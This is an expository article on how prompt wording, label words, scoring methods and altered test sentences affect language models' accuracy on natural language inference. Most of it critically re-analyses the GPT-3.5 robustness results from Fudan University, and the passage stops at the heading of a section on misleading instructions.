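# How prompt wording, task instructions and label formats change language models' performance on natural language inference

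## The inference task, the parts of a prompt and the scoring of answers

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads a premise, which it takes as given, and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (the neutral case). Computer scientists have used the task since the mid-2000s to test how well software handles meaning. The system is now often a large language model, which receives a prompt in ordinary language containing the two texts, a question about them, and usually a list of permitted answers. Models sometimes change their answers when only the wording around the two texts changes, which is called prompt sensitivity. Measuring it takes some care, because the labels are less clear-cut than they seem and because a computer has to convert the model's output into one of them.

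### The three labels and the main datasets

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) give a standard example, which they showed to the crowdworkers writing their corpus. The premise is a photo caption: "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, so the label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true of the same photo but need not be, so it is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, since the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

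Textual entailment is looser than logical entailment. In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if no possible situation makes the premise true and the hypothesis false, and the caption doesn't strictly rule out an indoor field. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, who organised the first public contest in the task, defined textual entailment in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) by what people would typically infer, given ordinary background knowledge. One of their examples pairs a text about a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal with the hypothesis that he died in 1993. He could have been wounded that May and died in 1994, but the annotators marked the pair as entailment because their guidelines counted very probable inferences as true. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* gives the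 later standard wording, under which a typical human reader "would infer that H is most likely true", where H is the hypothesis.

The line between entailment and neutral therefore depends on how probable the hypothesis must be. The line between neutral and contradiction depends on whether the two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", a pair that Bowman and colleagues discuss, contradict each other if they describe one event and are neutral if they may describe two. Tying every pair to a single photo reduced this ambiguity but did not remove it. Five people labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, and all five agreed on only 58% of them, though at least three agreed on 98%. Agreement was weakest on neutral, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.60 against 0.77 for contradiction (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected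 by chance). These ambiguities matter for prompts because asking what *must* be true is slightly different from asking what is *probably* true, and a careful person might answer the two questions differently.

Four datasets recur in the experiments on prompt wording. SNLI, the Stanford corpus that the dog example comes from, has 570,152 pairs built on photo captions. MNLI, from *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), has 433,000 pairs drawn from ten genres, including telephone calls, fiction and government reports. Its training data covers five of the genres. The "matched" test set comes from those five and the "mismatched" set from the other five, so papers often report two MNLI scores.

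The version of RTE that most people use comes from *GLUE*, a collection of language tests for which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) merged four of the early contest datasets. It has only two labels because they combined neutral and contradiction into "not entailment". Anyone who runs a three-answer prompt on RTE must therefore decide what to do with "maybe".

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built ANLI to be difficult for models. They gave people a premise and a target label and asked them to write hypotheses until a trained model got one wrong. Other people then checked that the intended label was right. They ran three rounds, each against a stronger model, and used longer premises than SNLI's. Instead of using technical terms, they asked writers for hypotheses that were "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. This wording was chosen to be easy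 for people to understand, whereas a language model may be given the labels "entailment" and "contradiction".

### What can vary in a prompt

Researchers write an instruction template, a fixed text with slots, and a program fills in each premise and hypothesis. *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), a shared library of about 2,000 templates, includes this one: "If PREMISE is true, is it also true that HYPOTHESIS?" The capitalized words mark the slots. A template comes with label words, which the model must produce to signal each class, and a rule that maps each word to its class. Some templates list the label words, and in early experiments models tended to do worse with templates that didn't.

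Take the dogs again, with the puppies as hypothesis. The correct label is neutral. A plain prompt would be:

> "Two dogs are running through a field." Given this sentence, is it true that "Some puppies are running to catch a stick"? Answer yes, no or maybe.

A change of instruction keeps everything else fixed:

> "Two dogs are running through a field." Does it follow from this sentence that "Some puppies are running to catch a stick"? Answer yes, no or maybe.

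A change of label words touches only the last line:

> "Two dogs are running through a field." Given this sentence, is it true that "Some puppies are running to catch a stick"? Answer entailment, contradiction or neutral.

That version reads oddly, since "entailment" is no answer to a yes-or-no question. The parts of a prompt are hard to vary one at a time, and an experiment that swaps label words may disturb the grammar as well. The order of the list is easier to isolate:

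> "Two dogs are running through a field." Given this sentence, is it true that "Some puppies are running to catch a stick"? Answer maybe, no or yes.

Last, the layout, with new line breaks and a closing cue:

> "Two dogs are running through a field."
>
> Given this sentence, is it true that "Some puppies are running to catch a stick"?
>
> Answer yes, no or maybe.
>
> Answer:

The premise, hypothesis and correct label are the same in all five prompts. Prompt sensitivity is any change in a model's answer from one prompt to another, after the label words are mapped back to classes.

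Input robustness is a different property. To test it, a researcher keeps the template, alters the premise or hypothesis, for instance by writing "Two dogs are sprinting across a meadow", and checks whether accuracy holds up. These changes can also alter the correct label, since adding "not" to the hypothesis may turn an entailment into a contradiction. The correct label must therefore be determined again for each altered pair, whereas a prompt test that only counts changed answers needs no correct labels.

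A model could cope well with changes to the prompt and badly with changes to the test sentences, or the reverse, so the two need separate measurements. Chen and colleagues (2023) measured both for GPT-3.5, using three prompts and altered test sentences. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) also measured both, across nine language tasks, in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*. Every model they tried with several prompts was sensitive to the choice, to a degree that varied by model and task. On altered sentences, newer models were about as fragile as older ones in most tasks. Ye, Chen and colleagues had picked the three best-performing prompts for each dataset, so the differences they found between prompts are probably smaller than an unselected set would show.

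All the prompts above are zero-shot, meaning they contain no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a handful of solved pairs before the question. "Few-shot" can also mean brief further training on a few examples, but in prompting experiments it nearly always means examples in the prompt. Few-shot prompts require further choices, such as which pairs to show and in what order. Ye and colleagues found that adding examples did not always help.

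### Instruction tuning and the GPT-3.5 models

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. Instruction tuning trains it further on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it learns to carry out new ones. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) instruction-tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets. They wrote ten templates for each dataset and picked one at random for every training example. For the NLI tests, they used a version instruction-tuned without NLI data or paraphrase data, because paraphrase tasks are too similar to NLI. With no examples in the prompt, this version scored higher on ANLI and RTE than GPT-3 did with examples. For models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same training worsened results on tasks that were not part of it.

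Sanh and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, got a similar result with T0, which outperformed GPT-3 on every NLI dataset they tested, although neither model had been trained on NLI. These models are now old, but their training method still matters here because a model trained on ten phrasings of each task should have learned that phrasing doesn't matter. For this reason, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, call reports of high prompt sensitivity in such models counterintuitive.

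Much of the early evidence concerns OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, whose development Ye and colleagues trace. OpenAI trained the base model, code-davinci-002, on both natural language and program code. It then trained that model further on answers written by people and on model-generated answers that human raters had given the top score, producing text-davinci-002. For text-davinci-003, it added reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on human comparisons between answers. The next model, gpt-3.5-turbo, was a cheaper version adapted for chat. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, both text-davinci models went offline on 4 January 2024, and the last gpt-3.5-turbo snapshot was due to follow on 23 October 2026. By November, OpenAI no longer listed that snapshot among pending shutdowns. Outsiders can no longer rerun the original experiments on these models in the usual way, so they must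 rely mostly on the published prompts and numbers.

### From the model's output to a label

There are two common ways to get a label from a model, and they can give different results for the same model and prompt.

Rank scoring never lets the model write anything. The program fills in the template, then asks how probable the model finds each label word as the next piece of text. It takes the most probable one as the answer and maps it to a class. Models handle text in chunks, or tokens, and a label may span several, so the score of a label made of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on is a product:

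score = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × …

This rule puts long labels at a disadvantage, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (2022) gives the usual correction, which is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The correction can reverse an answer even when the model and prompt stay the same. In an invented example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20 and the two tokens of "not sure" probabilities of 0.30 and 0.50. The product for "not sure" is 0.15, so "yes" scores higher. The average logarithm is −1.61 for "yes" and −0.95 for "not sure", so "not sure" scores higher after the correction.

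Wei and colleagues describe another weakness of rank scoring, which is that a model can spread its probability over many ways of saying the same thing. For example, a model might assign 0.25 to "yes", 0.20 to "true", 0.15 to "correct" and 0.30 to "no". The three words for agreement total 0.60, twice the probability of "no", yet rank scoring over "yes" and "no" returns "no". Wei and colleagues therefore added a list of the permitted answers to the end of the prompt, to steer the probability onto those words.

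In text parsing, the model writes freely, and a program searches the output for a label word and maps it to a class. Researchers have to decide in advance how to score an output in which the program finds no label word, or finds two. This decision can change the reported accuracy substantially. If 60 out of 100 answers are right, 20 are wrong and 20 are unreadable, accuracy is 60% if unreadable answers count as wrong and 75% if they are dropped.

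Suppose a model would reply "probably true" if allowed to answer freely. Rank scoring ignores that reply and compares only "yes", "no" and "maybe", and either "yes" or "maybe" could rank highest. A strict parser would find no label in the reply, while a loose parser whose label words are "true", "false" and "unclear" would find "true" and record entailment. A person following the SNLI instructions, where neutral covers whatever might be true, would probably record neutral. A person following the 2005 contest rules, which accept a very probable conclusion as entailed, might record entailment. Hua and colleagues argue that rank scoring and rigid parsing both mark many correct answers wrong only because of their wording, and they use a second language model to judge the answers instead.

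A prompt can change a score by changing how often the output can be turned into a label. Ye and colleagues saw this with davinci, the GPT-3 base model without instruction tuning. When they deleted the closing word "Answer" from their prompts, the share of usable outputs fell steeply on most of the datasets they tried.

Researchers also could not always choose the scoring method. In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* still listed token probabilities among the features missing from the company's chat interface, so researchers using it had to parse gpt-3.5-turbo's text instead of rank-scoring its answers. If a study rank-scores text-davinci-003 but parses gpt-3.5-turbo's text, a difference in their results may come from the scoring method as well as the models.

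### Equal scores and lopsided test sets

Most experiments report accuracy, the share of pairs with the correct label, once per prompt. Two prompts can have the same accuracy and still give different answers on many pairs. For example, if prompt A gets pairs 1 to 7 out of ten right and prompt B gets pairs 4 to 10 right, both score 70% but their answers differ on six pairs. Two prompts with the same accuracy *a* can differ on at most a share 2(1 − *a*) of the pairs (when *a* is at least one half), because every disagreement needs at least one wrong answer. This maximum is 20% of pairs at 90% accuracy and 60% at 70% accuracy, so a tie between middling scores is weak evidence of stability. Two models can also have the same accuracy but differ in how sensitive they are to prompt wording. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) note in *POSIX*, which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity,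 that standard benchmarks do not measure it.

The mix of labels in the test set matters as much. A model with a strong label bias, a tendency to favour one answer whatever the texts, gets only about a third of the answers right on a balanced three-label set. Williams and colleagues report that always giving the most frequent label scores 36.5% on MNLI's matched test set and 35.6% on the mismatched one. But when the neutral and contradiction labels in SNLI are merged, always answering "not entailment" scores 66%.

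If every pair in the set has the same correct label, accuracy is how often the model gives that label. The invented figures below are for two prompts, each tried on 100 entailment pairs and 100 non-entailment pairs.

| | "Yes" on entailment pairs | "Yes" on other pairs | Accuracy on entailment pairs alone | Accuracy on all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 60 | 20 | 60% | 70% |
| Prompt B | 80 | 40 | 80% | 70% |

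Prompt B scores 20 points higher on the entailment pairs alone but no higher on the full set. It produces 20 more "yes" answers in each half, and these are correct only for the entailment pairs.

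## GPT-3.5 with three prompts and altered test sentences

In March 2023, Chen, Ye and colleagues at Fudan University published *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, which tested how changes to prompts and test sentences affect GPT-3.5's performance. They used about 116,000 test items from 21 datasets covering nine language tasks. They mainly studied text-davinci-003, comparing it with text-davinci-002, text-davinci-001 (an instruction-tuned model from the older GPT-3 series), and smaller models, such as BERT, trained on each task's own data.

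The Fudan group altered the test items with 66 procedures from TextFlint, a toolkit that changes texts automatically, for instance by swapping words or adding sentences. Almost all the models in the original *TextFlint* (2021) paper lost a good deal of accuracy on altered texts, so the group had reason to expect similar losses from GPT-3.5.

Three of the 21 datasets test NLI: SNLI, MNLI-matched and MNLI-mismatched. For each dataset, Chen and colleagues collected many prompts, including some from the PromptSource library, and wrote others. They kept the three best-performing prompts per dataset.

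### The three prompts

All three NLI datasets share the same three zero-shot prompts. The first has the premise, followed by "Based on the previous passage, is it entailment or neutral or contradiction that" and the hypothesis. The second has "Suppose" before the premise, then a question about whether "we can infer" the hypothesis, and ends with a request to choose one answer from the list "entailment, contradiction, neutral". The third has "Given that" before the premise, followed by "Therefore, it must be entailment or contradiction or neutral that" and the hypothesis.

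All three prompts use the same label words, but the first puts "neutral" in the middle and the other two put it last. The first prompt asks about the label itself, the second asks a yes-or-no question and then offers three nouns as answers, and the third is a statement containing "must", which a reader might take to require strict logical necessity. Three prompts are too few to show which of these differences caused a gap in accuracy. Because the label words never change, the study also provides no evidence on whether "yes" and "no" would have worked better than "entailment" and "contradiction".

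The few-shot prompts also differ from the zero-shot prompts in ending with the cue "Answer:". Without that cue, the share of usable answers that Ye and colleagues got from the base model davinci fell from 100% to 71% on matched MNLI and from 86% to zero on SNLI. Many of the usable answers were wrong, and even with the cue, davinci scored about 30%, which is no better than guessing. Instruction-tuned models probably depend on the cue less, but Chen and colleagues did not test them with and without it.

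On SNLI, the few-shot prompts also differ from the zero-shot prompts in wording and label order. The first asks whether "we can conclude" that the hypothesis is true, and all three list the labels as neutral, contradiction, entailment, which reverses the order in two of the zero-shot prompts. A difference between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy on SNLI could therefore come from the examples, the cue, the wording or the label order. On MNLI, only the examples and the cue change.

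### Accuracy on unaltered sentences

Chen and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across the three prompts. The table shows these figures for unaltered sentences, along with the results Ye and colleagues later added for gpt-3.5-turbo.

| Test set | Solved examples | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 0 | 52.62 ± 6.64 | 64.26 ± 0.53 | 68.96 ± 2.93 |
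| | 1 | 68.60 ± 6.20 | 73.14 ± 4.80 | 71.69 ± 0.31 |
| | 3 | 70.30 ± 5.47 | 72.07 ± 5.69 | 68.98 ± 1.53 |
| MNLI mismatched | 0 | 49.93 ± 6.44 | 64.56 ± 0.32 | 69.24 ± 2.21 |
| | 1 | 51.12 ± 18.88 | 70.28 ± 5.21 | 72.96 ± 1.53 |
| | 3 | 61.81 ± 11.09 | 73.66 ± 3.44 | 73.20 ± 1.55 |
| SNLI | 0 | 47.40 ± 8.24 | 67.16 ± 3.26 | 62.57 ± 1.94 |
| | 1 | 72.20 ± 3.04 | 71.81 ± 4.12 | 68.97 ± 1.91 |
| | 3 | 72.43 ± 3.11 | 72.18 ± 2.37 | 68.23 ± 1.99 |

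The standard deviation of the three prompts' scores can be used to estimate the gap between the best and worst prompts. If *s* is the standard deviation, calculated by dividing by *n* − 1 (as the study's smallest test sets show it was), the gap is between 1.73*s*, when two prompts tie, and 2*s*, when the three scores are evenly spaced. For text-davinci-003 on matched MNLI, a deviation of 0.53 means that the best zero-shot prompt beat the worst by about one point. For text-davinci-002 on mismatched MNLI with one example, 18.88 means a gap of 33 to 38 points.

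Chen and colleagues report the best of text-davinci-003's three zero-shot scores, Ye and colleagues report another, and the third can be calculated from the mean. The scores are 64.67, 64.45 and 63.66 on matched MNLI, 64.93, 64.38 and 64.37 on mismatched MNLI, and 69.49, 68.56 and 63.43 on SNLI. All three sets of scores match the published deviations, so the reconstruction is probably right. Similar arithmetic for text-davinci-002 on matched MNLI gives roughly 59, 54 and 46.

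So the older model was far more sensitive to the choice among these prompts, at least without examples. Sampling error can't explain this. Ye and colleagues, who report the same figures for text-davinci-002 on these sets, tested it on 1,000 items per dataset, which gives each score a sampling error of about 1.6 points.

The selection of prompts might explain part of the contrast between the two models, though. Chen and colleagues do not name the model on which they compared candidate prompts. If it was text-davinci-003, the model they set out to study, then all three prompts were chosen to suit that model and may not have suited text-davinci-002. Whichever model they used, the selection left out weaker prompts, so the deviations for text-davinci-003 are probably too small.

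Three prompts are also too few to estimate a spread precisely. If they were random draws from a normal distribution of prompts, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about half the measured value to six times it. For text-davinci-003, with a measured value of 0.53, that is a range of about 0.3 to 3.3. Because the prompts were not random draws, the real uncertainty is harder to state, but it is not much smaller.

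Two prompts that score 64.67% and 63.66% could still disagree on as many as 72% of the pairs. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the answers changed from one prompt to another, so text-davinci-003's small deviations on MNLI show stable accuracy but not necessarily stable answers. The altered sentences give some reason to think the answers weren't stable.

### What the three alterations do

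TextFlint's alterations for NLI are called AddSent, NumWord and SwapAnt. The examples here are invented because Chen and colleagues don't print any altered NLI pairs.

AddSent adds a sentence, so "Two dogs are running through a field" might become "Two dogs are running through a field. The shop closes at six." If the added sentence is unrelated to the hypothesis, the correct label stays the same.

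NumWord replaces a number with a different one. For example, if a premise and hypothesis both mention two dogs running through a field, changing the hypothesis to seven dogs turns entailment into contradiction, provided that both sentences describe the same scene.

SwapAnt replaces a word with its opposite. For example, if the premise is that two dogs are running through a wet field, the hypothesis that they are running through a dry field contradicts it, subject to the same condition as before.

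Some of the new labels are disputable. If seven dogs are running through a field, then strictly, two dogs are too. Changing "seven" to "two" in the hypothesis therefore leaves an entailment if "two" means "at least two", but creates a contradiction if it means "exactly two". A prompt that asks what "we can infer" might well lead a careful reader toward the first reading.

A later version of the study spells out part of the labelling. Chen, Ye and colleagues, in *Robustness of GPT Large Language Models on Natural Language Processing Tasks*, a journal article of 2024 in Chinese, state that NumWord and SwapAnt turn entailment into contradiction in MRPC and QQP, two datasets of paraphrases. They do not state it for NLI. The NLI scores point the same way, however, and the clearest evidence comes from the weakest model, text-davinci-001:

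| Test set and prompt | All unaltered pairs | SwapAnt pairs, before | SwapAnt pairs, after | NumWord pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched, one example | 39.90 | 98.16 | 4.36 | 1.39 |
| SNLI, three examples | 44.60 | 41.27 | 89.68 | 87.94 |

A model that always answered "entailment" would score 100% on a set of only entailments and zero on a set of only contradictions. The first row of the table is very close to this pattern. In the second row, the same model does poorly overall but gets nearly nine out of ten altered pairs right, as a model leaning toward "contradiction" would. Both rows make sense if nearly all the SwapAnt pairs were entailments before the change and nearly all pairs were contradictions after either change. The NumWord pairs seem to have had mixed labels before the change, because models score about the same on the original pairs as on the full set.

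### Results on altered sentences

The next table shows the zero-shot results for text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. AddSent applies to every pair. The other two changes apply only to pairs with a suitable word, and their "before" columns cover only those pairs.

| Change | Test set | Pairs | text-davinci-003, before | after | gpt-3.5-turbo, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | MNLI matched | 9,815 | 64.26 ± 0.53 | 34.04 ± 1.85 | 68.96 ± 2.93 | 58.83 ± 4.30 |
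| | MNLI mismatched | 9,832 | 64.56 ± 0.32 | 34.26 ± 2.15 | 69.24 ± 2.21 | 60.37 ± 3.42 |
| | SNLI | 10,000 | 67.16 ± 3.26 | 34.11 ± 0.03 | 62.57 ± 1.94 | 49.40 ± 2.69 |
| NumWord | MNLI matched | 745 | 68.12 ± 1.42 | 51.62 ± 13.17 | 70.07 ± 2.46 | 22.37 ± 6.82 |
| | MNLI mismatched | 775 | 67.50 ± 0.25 | 39.81 ± 3.04 | 69.09 ± 1.94 | 19.18 ± 8.02 |
| | SNLI | 108 | 63.89 ± 2.45 | 73.77 ± 22.76 | 68.57 ± 5.08 | 51.23 ± 12.09 |
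| SwapAnt | MNLI matched | 199 | 70.11 ± 1.57 | 78.96 ± 6.20 | 80.07 ± 9.73 | 44.06 ± 9.43 |
| | MNLI mismatched | 255 | 67.76 ± 0.54 | 77.65 ± 2.71 | 78.30 ± 12.00 | 43.27 ± 9.97 |
| | SNLI | 523 | 81.39 ± 8.06 | 61.44 ± 17.44 | 88.75 ± 5.59 | 42.77 ± 9.83 |

AddSent, which adds an extra sentence, lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy the most. It fell to about 34% on all three test sets, which is what a model would get by giving the same label every time. BERT, trained on the task, still scored 55% on MNLI and 80% on SNLI, and gpt-3.5-turbo also did much better than text-davinci-003. On SNLI, text-davinci-003's scores had a deviation of 0.03 across the three prompts, the smallest in the table. This probably reflects the model's failure to tell the labels apart under any of the prompts, rather than stable performance on the task.

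The study's best-known NLI figure, an average performance drop of "up to 35.74%" given in the abstract, comes from AddSent. It matches the result for text-davinci-003 on mismatched MNLI with three examples, where the score fell from 73.66 to 37.92 after AddSent. The drop is in percentage points, and it doesn't measure prompt sensitivity, because only the test sentences changed and the prompts stayed the same. The study also reports a larger drop on SNLI with three examples, where SwapAnt lowered the same model's score by 49 points, from 94.65 to 45.41.

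Chen and colleagues also list "number sensitivity" among their main findings, describing GPT-3.5 as more sensitive to numbers than the task-trained models. Their zero-shot NLI results do not support this. On matched MNLI, NumWord lowered text-davinci-003's score by about 17 points, BERT's by 34 and the much stronger DeBERTa's by 43. After the change, text-davinci-003 and the four task-trained models all scored between 48% and 54%. Chen and colleagues themselves call the models comparable in number sensitivity when they discuss NLI.

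The description fits gpt-3.5-turbo better, since its score fell from 70% to 22% on matched MNLI and from 69% to 19% on mismatched MNLI. Ye and colleagues were surprised to see this in the newest model of the series and wrote that it did much worse on NumWord than the other four models. It did do much worse than text-davinci-003, but the other three scored only slightly higher than it on altered matched MNLI, between 25% and 30%, and it did better than two of them on SNLI.

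### How readily each prompt draws out "contradiction"

If nearly all the altered NumWord and SwapAnt pairs are contradictions, a prompt that makes the model slightly more likely to answer "contradiction" will look more robust, even if it is no more accurate on a balanced set. This could explain why text-davinci-003's three prompts were within about three points of each other on the 745 unaltered NumWord pairs of matched MNLI but 23 to 26 points apart on the altered versions.

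Chen and colleagues suggest something similar for the paraphrase datasets, where they also saw odd jumps in accuracy. They note that different prompts tend to produce different outputs and that SwapAnt turns a set containing only entailments into one containing only contradictions.

Several of the NLI results support the idea. For text-davinci-003, the deviation grew after the sentences were altered in all six zero-shot comparisons on NumWord and SwapAnt pairs. Small test sets do not explain this, because even with 108 pairs, sampling error is only about four points per prompt, far too little to produce a deviation of 22.76, and all three prompts used the same pairs.

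The largest standard deviation in the NLI results also fits. On the 523 unaltered SwapAnt pairs of SNLI, text-davinci-002 scored 58.76 ± 41.98 without examples. Accuracies of about 83, 83 and 10 would produce those figures. Other combinations would too, but in all of them the worst prompt scores between 10% and 16%. If these pairs are nearly all entailments, the model could have answered "entailment" most of the time with two prompts and hardly ever with the third. The gap is much smaller on the full SNLI set, where the scores are roughly 54, 50 and 38. That is about what we would expect if the same prompt produced both low scores. Entailments make up a third of the full set, so losing 73 points on them would lower overall accuracy by at most 24 points, and the model would regain some of those by giving the other two answers more often.

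One result speaks against a simple version of this explanation. Both halves of MNLI used the same three prompts. If one of them generally made text-davinci-003 more willing to answer "contradiction", the effect should appear in both halves. Yet after NumWord the deviation was 13.17 on the matched half and 3.04 on the mismatched half. The halves differ in genre, and perhaps a prompt's pull toward a label depends on the kind of text it comes with. That would make it a less tidy thing than a fixed leaning that one could measure once and subtract. (Later experiments on the choice of label words take up label bias and its correction.)

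A decisive test would need separate scores for each prompt or, better, a count of the labels the model gave. If a prompt biases the model towards "contradiction", the model should score low on the SwapAnt pairs before the change and high afterwards. Chen and colleagues publish only means and deviations for these subsets, so readers can't tell whether the same prompt scored low on one and high on the other. The label explanation is therefore a plausible account of the large deviations. It is well supported for text-davinci-001 but unproven for the GPT-3.5 models.

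With no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003's score on matched MNLI rose from 70% to 79% under SwapAnt. Chen and colleagues count this as much better robustness than that of the task-trained models, most of which fell by more than 20 points. But SwapAnt changes the correct answer from entailment to contradiction, so the model recognised 70% of one set of entailments and 79% of one set of contradictions. It is hard to say whether that makes it robust.

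### The effect of solved examples

Adding one solved example raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on unaltered sentences by 5 to 9 points. Two more examples added little on average. Chen and colleagues also tried six and nine examples, on 1,000 pairs per dataset, and for these they give only the score of the best prompt:

| | No examples | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 64.67 | 78.62 | 80.94 | 81.20 |
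| MNLI mismatched | 64.93 | 77.51 | 78.70 | 80.90 |
| SNLI | 69.49 | 74.73 | 81.00 | 82.20 |

On matched MNLI, three examples added 14 points for the best prompt but 8 points on average. The gains differed because the prompts scored almost the same without examples but diverged once examples were added. The published figures imply that one three-example prompt scored about 79 and the other two about 69 and 68. A researcher who tried only one of these prompts could have concluded that examples help a great deal or only a little, depending on the prompt.

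Examples increased sensitivity to the prompt in some cases and reduced it in others. On MNLI, they made text-davinci-003 more sensitive, with deviations rising from about half a point to between 3 and 6 points. The deviation for text-davinci-002 fell from 8.24 to about 3 points on SNLI but nearly tripled with one example on mismatched MNLI. Deviations for gpt-3.5-turbo never exceeded 3 points, with or without examples.

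The study concludes that examples make GPT-3.5 less robust in NLI. Adding one example to the prompt raised text-davinci-003's scores on the unaltered SwapAnt pairs by 16 to 25 points. It lowered scores on the altered pairs in all six cases, by 6 to 12 points after SwapAnt and by 8 to 19 after NumWord. If the labels are as the scores suggest, the example prompts made the model more likely to answer "entailment" and less likely to answer "contradiction".

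The shift toward "entailment" was the same for all three datasets, although the single example is an entailment for matched MNLI, a contradiction for mismatched MNLI and a neutral pair for SNLI. Copying the example's label therefore can't be the main reason for the shift, at least for this model. The label seems to affect the older text-davinci-001 more. On the unaltered SwapAnt pairs, that model scored 98% after the entailment example and 2% after the neutral one. But it still scored 92% after the contradiction example, and the datasets differ in more than their examples.

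The effect of examples on gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy depended on how the test sentences were altered. On matched MNLI, adding three examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 22% to 47% on NumWord pairs and from 44% to 83% on SwapAnt pairs, but lowered it from 59% to 43% on AddSent pairs. Ye and colleagues found changes in the same directions on the other two test sets. Perhaps accuracy fell on AddSent pairs because the model had more trouble finding the relevant sentence in a prompt that contained three other pairs, though neither study tests this.

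### "Neutral" film reviews and the conjecture about training labels

Chen and colleagues offer a conjecture about why GPT-3.5 is sensitive to how a task presents its labels. They base it on a different task, judging whether film reviews in the IMDB dataset are positive or negative. All three prompts asked for one of those two answers and also listed them as options. The models still answered "neutral" for some reviews, which counted as an error. The share of these answers grew with the number of examples in the prompt, and text-davinci-003's accuracy with the best prompt fell from 92.50% with no examples to 84.50% with nine.

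The paper suggests that OpenAI's instruction tuning may have included sentiment tasks with three labels, and that the model carried the third label over to a task with only two. More generally, it argues that the labels in a prompt should match those used in the model's training. For NLI, this would mean that a model does best with whichever label words its training data used, and that "entailment" may be a good or bad choice for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

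The idea is reasonable, but the film reviews give it limited support. Nobody outside OpenAI could check it against the training data, and Ye and colleagues note that the company's documentation does not specify which tasks were used in tuning. Examples labelled "positive" or "negative" show the model which answers to use, so they should weaken a habit from training, but here the habit seemed to grow stronger. Prompt length is another possible explanation. Film reviews are long, Chen and colleagues got better results with shorter examples, and Ye and colleagues attribute the rise in irrelevant answers to long inputs. Both causes could contribute if the model learned to answer "neutral" in training and long prompts make it lose track of the options.

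The NLI experiments could not test the conjecture because they used a single set of label words. Later researchers tested it more directly on models whose training instructions they knew.

### Newer models in the journal version

For the 2024 article, Chen and colleagues cut the study to 15 datasets and 61 alterations and added newer models: GPT-4, a June 2023 update of gpt-3.5-turbo, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA2. They also introduced a relative measure, the performance drop rate:

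drop rate = 1 − (accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before it)

For each dataset, they averaged this rate over the three prompts and all the alterations. The results for matched MNLI, without examples, were as follows.

| Model | Before | After | Average drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 67.49 | 54.88 | 19.52 ± 24.60 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 | 73.03 | 41.75 | 42.27 ± 21.87 |
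| gpt-3.5-turbo, June 2023 | 71.88 | 35.30 | 51.85 ± 20.03 |
| GPT-4 | 84.24 | 53.46 | 36.81 ± 9.04 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 46.76 | 27.64 | 34.77 ± 34.65 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion parameters | 54.47 | 44.70 | 12.52 ± 43.92 |
| BERT, trained on the task | 86.31 | 52.49 | 39.10 ± 4.13 |

The deviations in this table mix the differences between three prompts with the much larger differences between three alterations, so they don't measure prompt sensitivity. The "before" figure for text-davinci-003, 67.49, is the average of the 64.26, 68.12 and 70.11 that the earlier paper reports for the three alterations' separate subsets. BERT also has a deviation, even though it receives no prompt.

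The averages have a similar problem because each alteration counts equally, so the 199 SwapAnt pairs weigh as much as the 9,815 AddSent pairs. In relative terms, the accuracy of text-davinci-003 fell by 47% after AddSent and by 24% after NumWord, but rose by 13% after SwapAnt. In the average drop of 19.52%, the rise on a small set of contradictions offsets part of the fall on the full set. Text-davinci-003 has a smaller drop rate than GPT-4 largely because it started 17 points lower and ended at almost the same accuracy. The drop rate of the larger LLaMA2 model also looks better because its starting accuracy was low.

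With those cautions, the table shows that models with better accuracy on ordinary pairs were not yet much more accurate on altered ones. Apart from BERT, GPT-4 was by far the most accurate model on unaltered matched MNLI, but it still lost about 31 points on the altered pairs. On SNLI, its accuracy fell from 89% to 71%. The updated gpt-3.5-turbo was slightly less accurate on altered MNLI pairs than the earlier version, so the date of a model's snapshot could shift the results by several points. All of these models are now several generations old.

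The abstract of the journal version goes further and describes robustness problems as difficult to solve by "altering prompt content". The study provides little evidence of this for NLI. One experiment varied the number of examples in the prompt. Another altered the examples in the same way as the test sentences, which reduced the losses somewhat, but it covered only restaurant reviews, the recognition of names and reading comprehension. The study did not rewrite the instruction to see whether different wording would help the models with altered sentences, for instance by telling them to ignore irrelevant text or to compare the numbers.

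## Misleading and irrelevant instructions

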